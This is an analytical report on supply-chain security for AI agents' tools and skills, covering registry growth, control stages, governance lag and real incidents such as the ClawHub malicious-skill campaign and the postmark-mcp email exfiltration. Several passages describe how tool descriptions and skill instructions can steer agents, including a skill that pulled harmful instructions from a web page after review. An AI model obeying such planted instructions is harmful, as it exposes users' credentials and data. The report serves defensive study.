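# Governing the third-party tools that AI agents use, and how long organisations need to build the controls

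## What agents depend on, and what it means to control it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone to copy and paste would become an agent if it also used tools to look up the address and send the message. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tools as functions that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify things outside itself.

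Outsiders write many of the tools that AI agents use. A component is anything from outside an organisation that its agents load or call: a tool server, skill, plugin, software package or hosted service. A registry is a public catalogue where people or agents find and install components. An agent's supply chain consists of its components and the people and registries that write, distribute and update them. Governing that supply chain means deciding which components an agent may use and with what access, then enforcing that decision as the components change. Estimates of how long organisations need to do this range from 90 days to more than a decade, partly because people use the word "control" to mean quite different things.

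Two kinds of component come up repeatedly, MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that connecting M applications to N tools used to take up to M × N separate integrations, whereas with a shared protocol each application and each tool needs only one. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, distinguishes skills from tools by their structure. A tool performs one operation, while a skill can string several together and includes conditions for when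 to start and stop.

Both are young and already large. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an online tracker last updated on 15 November 2026, counts 64,935 servers in the official MCP Registry and about 656 million downloads in 30 days of the two main kits for building MCP software. The Model Context Protocol project's (2026) figure for July, close to half a billion a month, is consistent with that. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and Stein, working with similar data, could not observe whether anybody called the downloaded tools. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the ClawHub registry held more than 30,000 skills and the SkillsMP registry more than 546,000.

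### How a component reaches an agent

Suppose a company has an office assistant, an agent that reads its calendar and documents, and an employee wants the agent to send email too. A developer outside the company has written an MCP server with a tool named "send_email" and published it in a registry. Besides its name, the tool has a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it expects (a recipient, a subject line and the text).

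Li and colleagues point out that neither MCP nor the major skill marketplaces require review, so an agent may depend on a tool that nobody has checked. OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier mechanism introduced in 2023, went through automated and human checks before publication, ran entirely on the plugin provider's servers, and could perform only the operations in a declared list. Few developers or users took them up, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. A reviewed catalogue is therefore technically possible, but the rigid format that made plugins easy to review also helped make them unpopular.

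The employee finds the email server by searching the registry. Some agents can do this search themselves. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a supply chain in which agents discover, install, configure and invoke components while running.

In the next stage, loading, the employee installs the server and gives it a credential for a company mailbox. The assistant's software retrieves the server's list of tools and adds their names and descriptions to the text the model works from. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that a skill loads in steps. At startup, the agent puts only the name and description of each installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user request. If a request looks relevant to a skill, the agent reads that skill's full instruction file, and it opens any further files only when it needs them. The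 agent can run a script included in the skill without reading it, in which case the model sees the script's output but not its code.

The component runs when the employee asks the model to tell the Berlin office that Thursday's meeting has moved. The model selects "send_email" and fills in the three inputs, and the server sends the message. If the publisher hosts the server, the code runs on the publisher's machines, and the publisher may have access to the mailbox. If the server is local, the code runs on the employee's own computer and can reach whatever the employee's account can reach, unless something confines it.

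How tightly a skill is confined depends on the software that hosts the agent. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, found that as of February 2026, skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, ran with the agent's full system privileges. Li and colleagues describe a skill that runs inside a sandbox (a walled-off environment) on Anthropic's programming interface but with full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since added optional isolation modes.

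Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) says the application must get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, because tools amount to "arbitrary code execution". It also states that the protocol cannot enforce this requirement. In practice the employee clicks "allow", perhaps once, and from then on the company depends on the email server's author, the registry, whatever packages the author used and anyone who gains control of the author's account. An intruder who takes over that account also takes over every installation that accepts the author's updates.

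### Where agents depart from ordinary software

Most of that story would hold for a phone app or a browser extension. Two parts of it would not.

One difference between an agent's tools and ordinary software libraries is that a tool's description affects whether the agent uses it. A programmer may read a library's documentation before using it, but the documentation doesn't affect how the code runs. An agent's model reads the description and acts on it. Li and colleagues write the choice of a skill as a function r(q, m), where q is the user's request and m is the skill's name and description; the model returns 1 if it judges the skill relevant and 0 if not. The skill's author writes m, and so influences when agents use the skill. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada,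 New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. It recommends a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language.

A tool's description can also affect what the agent does after selecting the tool. Database programmers long ago dealt with a related problem by sending a query and the values a user enters through separate channels, so that an entered value can never become a command. Skills lack this separation, because the author's instructions and the material the agent works on reach the model as the same kind of text. Li and colleagues judge that MCP keeps a partial separation, since the model fills in typed fields instead of following free-form directions, but the model still reads the tool's description. If the email tool's author adds a sentence to the description about what to do before sending, the assistant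 may do it, and a reviewer who checks only the code will miss the change.

Users also approve less than a skill can do. Li and colleagues distinguish all the actions open to an agent from the subset that a skill declares. The user reads the description and approves something like that subset, but the skill receives access to all the actions. A skill's author can list the tools it may use in an optional field, but the standard does not require anyone to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents does not read it.

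Agents also differ from conventional software in when they acquire their dependencies. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SOK* that developers of conventional software declare, resolve and verify its dependencies before deployment, while an agent assembles some of its dependencies as it works. In their example, a company's AI agent has to book a trip to Berlin. It searches the web for hotels, reads a blog post about a corporate discount, and downloads and runs a code library that the post recommends. Nobody at the company knew of that library when they deployed the agent.

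Yang and colleagues conclude that such a supply chain is open-ended and that nobody can list it in full. That seems right for an agent with free access to the web and a package installer. It is too strong for an agent that an administrator has restricted to six approved tools, because the model still chooses tools during the task but only from those six. Ordinary software is also less fixed than the contrast with agents implies, since hosted services have always been able to change while customers are using them.

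Even the restricted agent's list of tools can change, because the Model Context Protocol allows a server to change the tools it offers over time. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, adds that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or data access without fresh approval, so a harmless service could later reach sensitive resources without triggering a review. Skills have the same weakness. According to Li and colleagues, approval is tied to a skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so it still applies after the skill is edited.

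### The standard controls and what they assume

Security teams already have a set of controls for outside software. Each one rests on an assumption about the thing under control.

| Control | What it does | What it assumes about a component |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and SBOM | An inventory lists what is in use. An SBOM (software bill of materials) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. | Its parts are stable, and standard files name them. |
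| Pinning | Fixes an agent to one reviewed version, so that the agent does not accept an update automatically. | It is a copy that stays the same until the customer replaces it. |
| Signing and provenance | A signature ties a file to its signer and exposes later tampering. Provenance is a signed record of where and how someone built the component. | The threat is an impostor or a tamperer, and the real publisher means well. |
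| Scanning | Searches a component for known flaws or malicious patterns. | Harmful behaviour leaves traces in the files or in a test run. |
| Least privilege | Gives a component only the access its task requires. | Somebody can work out in advance what access that is. |
| Third-party risk management | The organisation assesses, contracts with and monitors its outside suppliers. | It has an identifiable supplier, and there is time to ask questions before use. |

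Agent components strain all six to different degrees. SBOM generators read package manifests and build records, so according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) they cannot recover a dependency that a skill's author mentions only in the written instructions. Even a complete SBOM would list what software consists of but not what an agent has the authority to do, according to *AgentRiskBOM* (2026). *AgentFlow* proposes a wider list that includes which agents can call which tools, which resources those tools reach, and which safeguards control high-impact actions. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) separates the skills in an inventory from those an agent activated in a particular run, and identifying the activated skills requires a record made at runtime. After an incident, the company with the email tool would want both the inventory and the list of activated skills.

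Pinning works well for a skill folder or a local server, provided someone also pins the packages it depends on. It does little for a hosted service, because the company can fix the address its assistant connects to, but the publisher can replace the code behind that address at any time.

Signing and provenance prove less than people tend to expect, because they do not show that a component is harmless. In-toto, an established system, lets a user verify the steps a piece of software went through from the start of the project to deployment. But if the email tool's own author decides to send a copy of every message elsewhere, and builds and signs that version in the usual way, every check will pass.

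Wang and colleagues describe three types of scanner and what each can miss. Fixed rules catch known patterns but can miss rewritten code or malicious intent expressed in plain language. Scanners that use a language model generalise better, but the text they inspect can mislead them. Running a component in a sandbox reveals only the behaviour that the test triggers. They give the example of a skill that poses as a troubleshooting aid. Its instructions call for a diagnostic bundle, its configuration file adds the user's credentials to the bundle, and its script uploads the result. Each file looks ordinary for a troubleshooting tool, so the theft becomes apparent only when someone reads all three together.

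Least privilege is harder to apply because, as Bhardwaj observes, MCP servers declare the types of their inputs and outputs but not the capabilities they need. A server described as a file search tool might also run system commands. An administrator can still impose limits from outside, for instance by issuing a mailbox credential that allows sending but not reading. Of the six controls, this one probably depends least on whether the component behaves as declared, and it would protect the office assistant most. But it cannot distinguish good from bad uses of the same permission, so a tool allowed to send email could still send it to the wrong person.

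Third-party risk management is the worst fit. It was developed for named suppliers that sign contracts and have staff to answer questionnaires. According to Li and colleagues, no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so anyone could have written a popular skill.

The five countries' agencies recommend an SBOM, a trusted registry of third-party components, a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions, and logs of what the agent does with those tools. These measures are familiar, and the work for an organisation is in carrying them out every week.

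### Four stages of a control

An organisational control is a repeated process with an owner, a decision rule, a means of enforcement and a record. A policy document has at most an owner and a decision rule, and an installed scanner may have only a means of enforcement. For the office assistant, the security team might own a control over new components. The rule would be that no agent may load a version of a component until a reviewer has approved it. The assistant's software would refuse anything not on the approved list, and a log would record each request and decision.

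Organisations do not acquire this in one go, and it helps to separate four stages.

- **Written.** Management has adopted the rule and named an owner. An employee can still install the email server, because nothing prevents it.
- **Operating for one team.** In one department the block is on, reviewers handle real requests and the log fills up. The other departments carry on as before.
- **Covering every agent in use.** The block applies across the organisation, including to agents that staff set up without telling anyone. The hard part is usually finding those agents, and a company cannot honestly claim this stage without a current inventory.
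- **Tested.** Somebody has tried to get an unapproved component, and an altered version of an approved one, past the control. The organisation has recorded the result and fixed what failed.

"Tested" means that the control has been tested at full coverage, because a block that works in one department is weak evidence that it will stop an agent on a laptop in another. A careful company would also run small tests much earlier, during the single-team stage. Moving from one team to every agent is a different kind of task from the earlier steps. One team can agree on a list of twenty components over a few meetings, but reviewers for a whole organisation face hundreds of requests, conflicting needs and people with good reasons for an exception.

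### Measuring governance lag

Governance lag is the time between a component type coming into common use and a working control over it being in place. The start date, t₀, is the day the component type passes a stated threshold of use, within one organisation or across many. The end date, tₖ, is the day the control reaches a stated stage, k. The lag for that stage is tₖ − t₀.

Consider a made-up insurer. Month 0 is the month in which a quarter of its teams have agents that load skills.

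| Stage | What has happened at the insurer | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The board adopts a rule that security staff must review every skill. | 3 months |
| Operating for one team | Agents in the claims department load skills only from an approved list. | 8 months |
| Covering every agent in use | The same block applies to all agents, including those that staff set up alone. | 20 months |
| Tested | Outside testers have tried to get round the block, and the insurer has closed the holes they found. | 26 months |

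The insurer could truthfully report a lag of either 3 or 26 months. Only the last two rows show protection for the whole company, and only the final row includes evidence that the protection works. Strictly, then, the control counts as working from month 26.

The choice of start date also matters, and it changes short lags the most proportionally. Suppose the skill format had come out five months before month 0, and the insurer counted from its release. The lag to a written rule would rise from 3 months to 8, nearly three times as long, while the lag to a tested control would rise from 26 months to 31, about a fifth longer.

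Real start dates are also hard to settle. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, but *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that developers downloaded the protocol's TypeScript kit only 13,822 times that month, compared with about 20.9 million times in May 2025. Either month is defensible as the start. When the NSA wrote in May 2026 that MCP's spread had outpaced the development of its security model, the gap had been open for eighteen months counting from November 2024, or twelve counting from May 2025.

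An end date can also move. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the protocol's sessions, and the Model Context Protocol project warned that developers whose software relied on session identifiers would face migration work. Under the project's new deprecation policy, features marked for removal keep working for at least twelve months. An organisation moving at the insurer's pace needs twelve months just to get from one team to every agent, so the protocol could have changed by the time it finishes the rollout. If the change breaks the control, the lag reopens until somebody repairs the control.

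## What recorded attacks show

Between August 2025 and November 2026, attackers reached users through skills, an MCP server, ordinary software packages, an editor extension and a hosted service. Some published a component that was harmful from the start. Others took over a component or supplier that people already relied on, which a reviewer is much less likely to spot. The missing control varied, but in most cases organisations could already have had it in place.

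### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Publishing a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, had few requirements in January 2026. *ClawHub* (2026), the registry's documentation as it stood on 2 February, described the registry as "open by default" and required only that a publisher's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, be at least a week old.

The first malicious skill was uploaded on 27 January, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. A few more followed over the next two days. A mass upload began on 31 January, mostly from one account, hightower6eu. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers, office integrations and software updaters. Their instructions told the user to install an extra program first, which stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

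The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February, five days after the first upload and one day after the mass upload began, and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills on the registry. Koi identified 341 as malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. A second team, OpenSourceMalware, found the same skills independently. Its report, *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), describes finding the first harmful skill within minutes. Many of the harmful instructions were in plain text in a skill's opening paragraph.

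Checking each skill before anyone could install it would have limited the harm, but ClawHub did almost no such checking. Antiy points out that phone app stores had run such checks for years. An AI-assisted review was probably feasible, even though Koi argues that manual review cannot keep up once a registry holds more than 2,000 skills. Koi reports in the same post that one researcher and one agent went through the whole registry in about two days.

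Ordinary antivirus scanning would not have been enough. When the malware-scanning service VirusTotal examined one of the skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, no antivirus engine flagged it. The package contained almost no code, because the harm came from people following its instructions. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February, announced a scanner that uses a language model to read a skill's instructions along with its scripts. A suitable automated check for this type of component therefore became available only after the campaign had begun.

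Users could protect themselves to some extent without the registry's help. OpenClaw could already run skills in a sandbox, though only if the user chose to. An employer could also have kept its own list of approved skills. The published reports identify malicious skills and the accounts behind them but not the victims, so they don't show whether any affected employer had such a list.

ClawHub's maintainers removed malicious skills more slowly and less completely than researchers found them. OpenSourceMalware's researchers contacted the maintainers several times and reported that most of the skills were still online. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reports that ClawHub's maintainer admitted the registry could not be secured. According to Antiy's timeline, a GitHub notice on 3 February said that the maintainers had removed the relevant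 skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy still found 60 skills from one account, with 14,285 downloads in total.

Deleted skills also survived in copies outside the registry. ClawHub kept a public copy of its database on GitHub, which many people had cloned for their own use. OpenSourceMalware found that the maintainers were deleting skills from the registry but not from this copy. The same problem occurred in a later campaign on another registry, skills.sh. Li and colleagues report that one malicious skill was installed more than 1.7 million times there during July 2026. The hosting platforms took it down within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines, and the skill standard gives registries no way to recall them.

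### Where 341, 824 and 1,184 come from

Later accounts disagree about who produced the larger counts of malicious ClawHub skills. Each number has a traceable origin, and they measure different things.

| Count | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi, 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 listed at the time |
| 386 | OpenSourceMalware, updated to 3 February | Malicious skills from seven named accounts |
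| 1,184 | Antiy, 5 February | Malicious packages in the registry's whole upload history, from twelve accounts |
| 824 | Koi, update of 16 February | Koi's findings after the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

The largest count came eleven days before the second largest, so sorting the counts by size does not put them in date order. Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already deleted, so its 1,184 cannot be treated as a share of the 3,498 skills that remained on the registry when Antiy published. Koi's 824 seems to be a running total that grew from the original 341, so it probably includes deleted skills too.

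Counts of skills from the account hightower6eu vary widely with the method used. VirusTotal had analysed 314 of the account's skills by 2 February and judged all of them malicious. OpenSourceMalware listed 354, and Antiy found 677 by searching the upload history.

The "400+" in Security Affairs' headline appears to come from adding the two waves OpenSourceMalware described, one of 28 skills and one of 386. OpenSourceMalware's breakdown by account reaches 386 only by including a publisher whose skills were all in the first wave, so the total of 414 counts some skills twice.

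### What ClawHub changed

The registry first responded by adding a reporting feature. According to The Hacker News (2026), any signed-in user could report a skill, and ClawHub would hide it after more than three people had done so. Each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time. Those limits might suit an occasional bad upload, but simultaneously hiding all 341 skills Koi identified would have taken 1,364 reports from at least 69 people, unless moderators stepped in.

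VirusTotal had urged registries to scan skills at publication and offered to help. OpenClaw accepted, and *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, dates the announcement to 7 February. From then on, ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal classed as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw cautioned that the scans would miss some threats, such as a skill that uses ordinary language to direct an agent towards harm.

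Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the new checks had not blocked. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly reported one of them in March, but it was still available to download in mid-May. Two others made money for the publisher without conventional theft, by using the agent's financial advice or the cryptocurrency it controlled. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

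ClawHub also began checking skills before making them available, whereas in February it had scanned them after publication. By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stayed out of search and could not be installed until it had passed automated checks, and ClawHub did not publish a release whose checks kept failing or timed out. The registry had added more scanners by then, including one from the Chinese company Tencent. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks on publishers, which can lead to an automatic warning and then to action against the account. A user-written guide on ClawHub quotes an error message requiring a GitHub account at least 14 days old, which is weak evidence that the registry doubled its original minimum account age.

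ClawHub had a scanner running eleven days after the first malicious skill. It could move that fast because every skill on the registry passes through a single checkpoint that one team controls. A company whose agents load components from several registries, websites and suppliers doesn't have a checkpoint like this until it builds one.

### A mail tool that changed after installation

The office assistant's email tool in the earlier made-up example has a real counterpart. Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email from their software. On 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with no connection to Postmark published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. At first the server did only what was advertised, but version 1.0.16 also sent the developer a copy of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First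 Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates that version to 17 September.

According to Postmark, the attacker built trust over 15 versions before adding the harmful change. If both dates are right, all 15 appeared within about two days. Anyone who checked the package's age would have had a reason to wait, and asking Postmark would have revealed that it had not published any MCP server on npm.

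Koi noticed the change when its monitoring software flagged the new version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates the company's report to 25 September, eight days after the harmful release. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, followed early the next day. The Stack reported that the developer deleted the package after Koi made contact. The package was gone from npm by the end of September, but anyone who had already installed it still had to remove it and replace any credentials it might have exposed.

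Pinning the package to one version and reviewing each update would have protected people who installed one of the first 15 versions. npm had supported pinning for years. Pinning would not have protected people who first installed the server after 17 September, who needed a check on who the publisher was. Least privilege would have stopped the copies only if it had restricted which addresses the tool could send to, and few businesses could work with that restriction.

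### Trusted projects that attackers took over

With postmark-mcp the publisher was the attacker. In two cases from 2026 the publishers were well-known projects with honest maintainers.

Trivy is Aqua Security's free scanner for known software flaws. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. On 19 March 2026, attackers with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected most version labels on the add-on that runs it on GitHub. Researchers noticed the same day, and Aqua withdrew the release within hours. Aqua traced the attack to an earlier intrusion, after which it had not fully replaced the exposed credentials.

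LiteLLM, a gateway through which software can call many different AI models, was one of the projects running Trivy. Its maintainers believe the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through the compromised scanner. On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. A developer at the company FutureSearch found the problem that day, after a computer ran out of memory and crashed. LiteLLM had been installed as a dependency of an MCP server running inside a code editor, without the developer choosing it. PyPI blocked the two versions within hours.

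Pinning was available here too, and this time there is evidence that it worked. LiteLLM's maintainers reported that users of the project's official container image were unaffected because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. The five days between the two compromises also left time to replace every credential that Trivy could have reached. To do that, a project's maintainers needed an inventory that included security tools and showed where Trivy ran and which secrets it could reach.

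On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, within about six minutes. Without stealing a maintainer's password, they got their own code into the project's automated build system, which then published the packages under TanStack's name. The provenance records were valid because the packages had come from that build system. The attack succeeded even though TanStack had adopted the short-lived publishing credentials that npm's reforms encouraged in place of stored ones.

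An outside researcher raised the alarm after about twenty minutes, and the maintainers marked the affected versions as unsafe and had npm remove them. Requiring a second person to approve each TanStack release would probably have stopped the attack, and GitHub already offered a way to enforce that rule. A company that accepted only versions at least a day old would never have installed any of the 84. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, had included a setting for this since September 2025. Such a waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to be responsible for exceptions.

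### A supplier under contract

Drift was a chat service that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft sold it under ordinary contracts. Many businesses connected Drift to their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Each connection relied on an access token, a stored credential that let Drift in without a password.

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google's threat intelligence team published a report on the attack on 26 August and later estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft's investigators found that the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June.

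Many of the affected organisations had third-party risk management. They included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which assess suppliers professionally. A questionnaire sent to Salesloft in the spring would not have revealed the intruder, because Salesloft did not yet know about the intrusion.

Okta, which sells login systems, reported that attackers tried to use a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. That restriction limits what someone can do with a stolen token, which a signed contract does not. Salesforce customers could set it before August 2025, but many had not done so. Drift was not an MCP server or a skill, but an agent connected to a hosted tool depends on the same sort of stored token.

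### The Cursor marketplace

In the latest example, reported by Arghire on 2 November 2026 in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, an attacker published a malicious Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor built around AI. The extension gathered information about the computer it ran on and tried to open a connection that would let an outsider reach it.

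A list of approved extensions would have kept this one off company computers, unless a reviewer had approved it. Visual Studio Code, the editor Cursor is built on, has let administrators enforce such a list since late 2024, so the idea was not new. Blocking unexpected outgoing connections would have limited the damage on computers that already had the extension.

### What case reports cannot show

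None of these cases shows how common attacks are. ClawHub comes closest, because Koi checked the whole registry and found 341 malicious skills out of 2,857, or 12 per cent. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's figure of about 17 per cent for the skills Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first weeks. But two accounts uploaded 90 per cent of the packages in Antiy's count. The percentages mostly reflect how many packages a couple of publishers uploaded, so they are a poor guide to the risk of installing a popular skill.

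Download figures also do not show how many users were affected. Li and colleagues report that the ClawHub attackers inflated their download counts to rank higher in searches. Koi wrote that postmark-mcp was part of hundreds of developers' workflows. The Hacker News gave its total downloads as 1,643, but a download does not show that anybody connected a mailbox.

Nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed, and some of the successful detections owed a lot to luck. The malicious LiteLLM versions were discovered because they crashed the computer, through what FutureSearch judged to be a programming mistake. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for weeks. The short gaps between release and discovery, such as twenty minutes for TanStack or eight days for postmark-mcp, are poor evidence of what is typical because they come only from attacks that somebody caught.

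Research collections have their own selection effects. Li and colleagues include an incident only if its discoverer published a technical account, and five of their seven incidents are researchers' demonstrations or disclosures of flaws. In one, from June 2026, the company Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents with a skill that had passed every scanner the company tried. The skill's files were harmless, and the harmful instructions came from an outside web page after the review. This is good evidence that such an attack can work at scale, but it does not show whether criminals have carried one out.

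Most of what is known about ClawHavoc and postmark-mcp comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Koi ends its ClawHub post with a pitch for its products and promotes Clawdex, a free checking tool that is itself a skill on ClawHub. In an update two weeks later, Koi listed fake security scanners among the new malicious skills on ClawHub. Antiy recommends its own antivirus software. Unit 42, which cites Koi's findings, belongs to a company that now sells Koi's product.

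I would not discount the core findings because of commercial interest. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, and VirusTotal's analysis of the campaign identified two of the same malware files. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases get attention and how writers describe them. Cases where an agent misused a legitimate tool because nobody had limited its permissions may well be under-reported, since they are harder to use in promoting a product than a malicious file that a company's scanner can detect.

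Victims also often have reasons to keep quiet. Many of Drift's customers did disclose what had happened, partly because Salesloft had a customer list and could tell them. Nobody has such a list for a skill that people copied from a public folder.

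## What counts of registries and tests of vetting show

Attack reports don't show how many components a registry has to check or how good its checks are. Researchers have studied both by copying whole registries and by running scanners on skills that people had already examined. Two security companies took a more direct approach, submitting their own components to see who would accept them.

Most of this evidence concerns registries, especially ClawHub. It can help date the start of governance lag and show that a check was missing or weak on a particular day. Only one piece, a small firm's trial, comes from an organisation trying to control what its own agents load.

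### How fast ClawHub grew

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares three snapshots of the ClawHub registry. The number of listings nearly doubled from 33,399 on 20 March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June, and reached 68,096 by 14 July.

The June and July figures come from full crawls. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed the March figure from archived files and the creation dates of listings still there in June, because a later crawl had overwritten much of the first. Growth was about 95 per cent under each of the four definitions of a listing they tried, so the doubling doesn't seem to depend on how they counted.

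The number of listings created each month peaked in March and had dropped to a fraction of that level by May. Of the listings visible in June, 63 per cent were created in March or April.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 66,157 ClawHub skills on 20 April for *From Instructions to Exploits*, and Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) counted 67,453 on 31 May for *ClawHub Security Signals*. Both totals are higher than Xiong and Zhang's for late June, even though the registry was growing, so the three teams can't have been counting quite the same thing. A gap of two thousand makes little difference to the growth rate, but it matters more to anyone checking whether a particular malicious skill was still on the registry.

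Counts like these can supply a start date for governance lag. If 50,000 listings is the threshold for common use, ClawHub's start date falls between 20 March and 22 June. But listings are a weak measure of use, and half of the June listings had 515 downloads or fewer.

### How much reviewing that would take

ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, a net gain of 31,776, or about 349 a day. Having a person review that many new listings, at an assumed 15 minutes each, would take about 87 hours a day, or the work of about 15 people on 40-hour weeks.

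The 15 minutes per skill is the uncertain part of this estimate. If each review took five minutes, as it might for a short skill with no scripts, the load would fall to 29 hours a day. If each took an hour of careful reading, it would rise to 349 hours.

Net growth also understates how many skills arrive, because it subtracts those removed. Xiong and Zhang's data allow a rough correction. Of the listings present in June, 34,144 dated from after the March snapshot, which works out to 375 new listings and about 94 hours of work a day. The gap between arrivals and net growth was wider from 22 June to 14 July. The registry grew by only 133 listings a day in that period, but 4,522 of the July listings had not been there in June, or about 206 new ones a day. Even these figures miss any skill that was added and removed between two crawls.

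They also leave out updates. About 41 per cent of the June listings had more than one version. If approval covers a single version, as it should, every update needs another review, and unreviewed updates form a backlog.

A company that uses skills faces a much smaller job, because it only has to review the skills its own staff ask for. A registry could start with its most-downloaded skills. The top 1 per cent of ClawHub's listings by downloads had 21 per cent of all downloads, and reviewing those 652 skills would take about 163 hours. But attackers have inflated download counts before, and a new malicious skill with an accurate count would be near the bottom of the queue.

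### What users can tell from a listing

Registry operators often hope that users will do some of the checking. There was little sign of this on ClawHub, where Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86 per cent of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2 per cent had any comments.

Stars and comments measure scrutiny imperfectly, because people can read a skill closely without leaving either, or star it without opening the file. Still, a user looking at most ClawHub listings would find no opinion from anyone else. Almost every listing named an owner, but that is only an account, not a verified identity.

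The same skills often involve privileged capabilities, such as running commands, using the network or handling credentials. Xiong and Zhang wrote rules to search for signs of twelve kinds of privileged capability, and found at least one sign in 85.06 per cent of the 64,324 skills they could read. Signs of running commands appeared in 58 per cent, network access in 57 per cent, and destructive actions such as deleting files in under 2 per cent.

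The 85 per cent figure is based on wording. A web address in the instructions can count as a sign of network access even if an agent would never use it or the host software would block it. Xiong and Zhang have not yet checked the rules against a hand-labelled sample, so the figure could be much too high or much too low.

Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from the structured fields where a skill's author can declare what the skill needs; the rest came from searching the text. An administrator who wants to apply least privilege, granting a skill only the access it requires, will therefore nearly always have to read the skill's text to work out what it needs.

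Simple facts about a listing weren't a useful shortcut either. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven features, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, were linked to a skill still being listed at a later date, which isn't the same as being safe. None of the links held up across all their comparisons. In the March data, skills that stayed listed had fewer downloads than those that disappeared. In the June data they had more overall, but among the older listings they again had fewer. A registry that wrote download counts into its rules in March would have been relying on a pattern that reversed in the overall June data.

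This kind of audit may become harder for outsiders. During the study, ClawHub's public copy of its skill files became inaccessible, and the registry stopped returning the text of comments. Deleted malicious skills had remained in the public copy in February, so losing it closed off one way for them to spread, but also removed the files that researchers had used to check the registry's work.

### What became of 627 malicious skills

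Zhao and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, ran their own scanner over the 66,157 skills they had collected and flagged 2,473 as possibly malicious. They ran these in an isolated environment, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1 per cent of the collection. On 15 July, 86 days after the collection date, they looked for the 627 in ClawHub's public records and could identify only 23. The registry had labelled 19 of these malicious and four suspicious.

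The registry no longer listed 604 of the 627 skills, or 96 per cent. This doesn't show that it can clean up within three months, because Zhao and colleagues give no removal dates, and a skill that vanished on 21 April counts the same as one that vanished on 14 July.

Many of the 604 had probably been deleted before April. The account hightower6eu, which led the ClawHub campaign in January, published 354 of the 627. OpenSourceMalware had listed the same number from that account around the time of the registry's clean-up in early February. The most likely explanation is that the April collection included archived copies of deleted skills, which would also explain why it was larger than Xiong and Zhang's count in June. However, Zhao and colleagues describe all 66,157 as publicly available.

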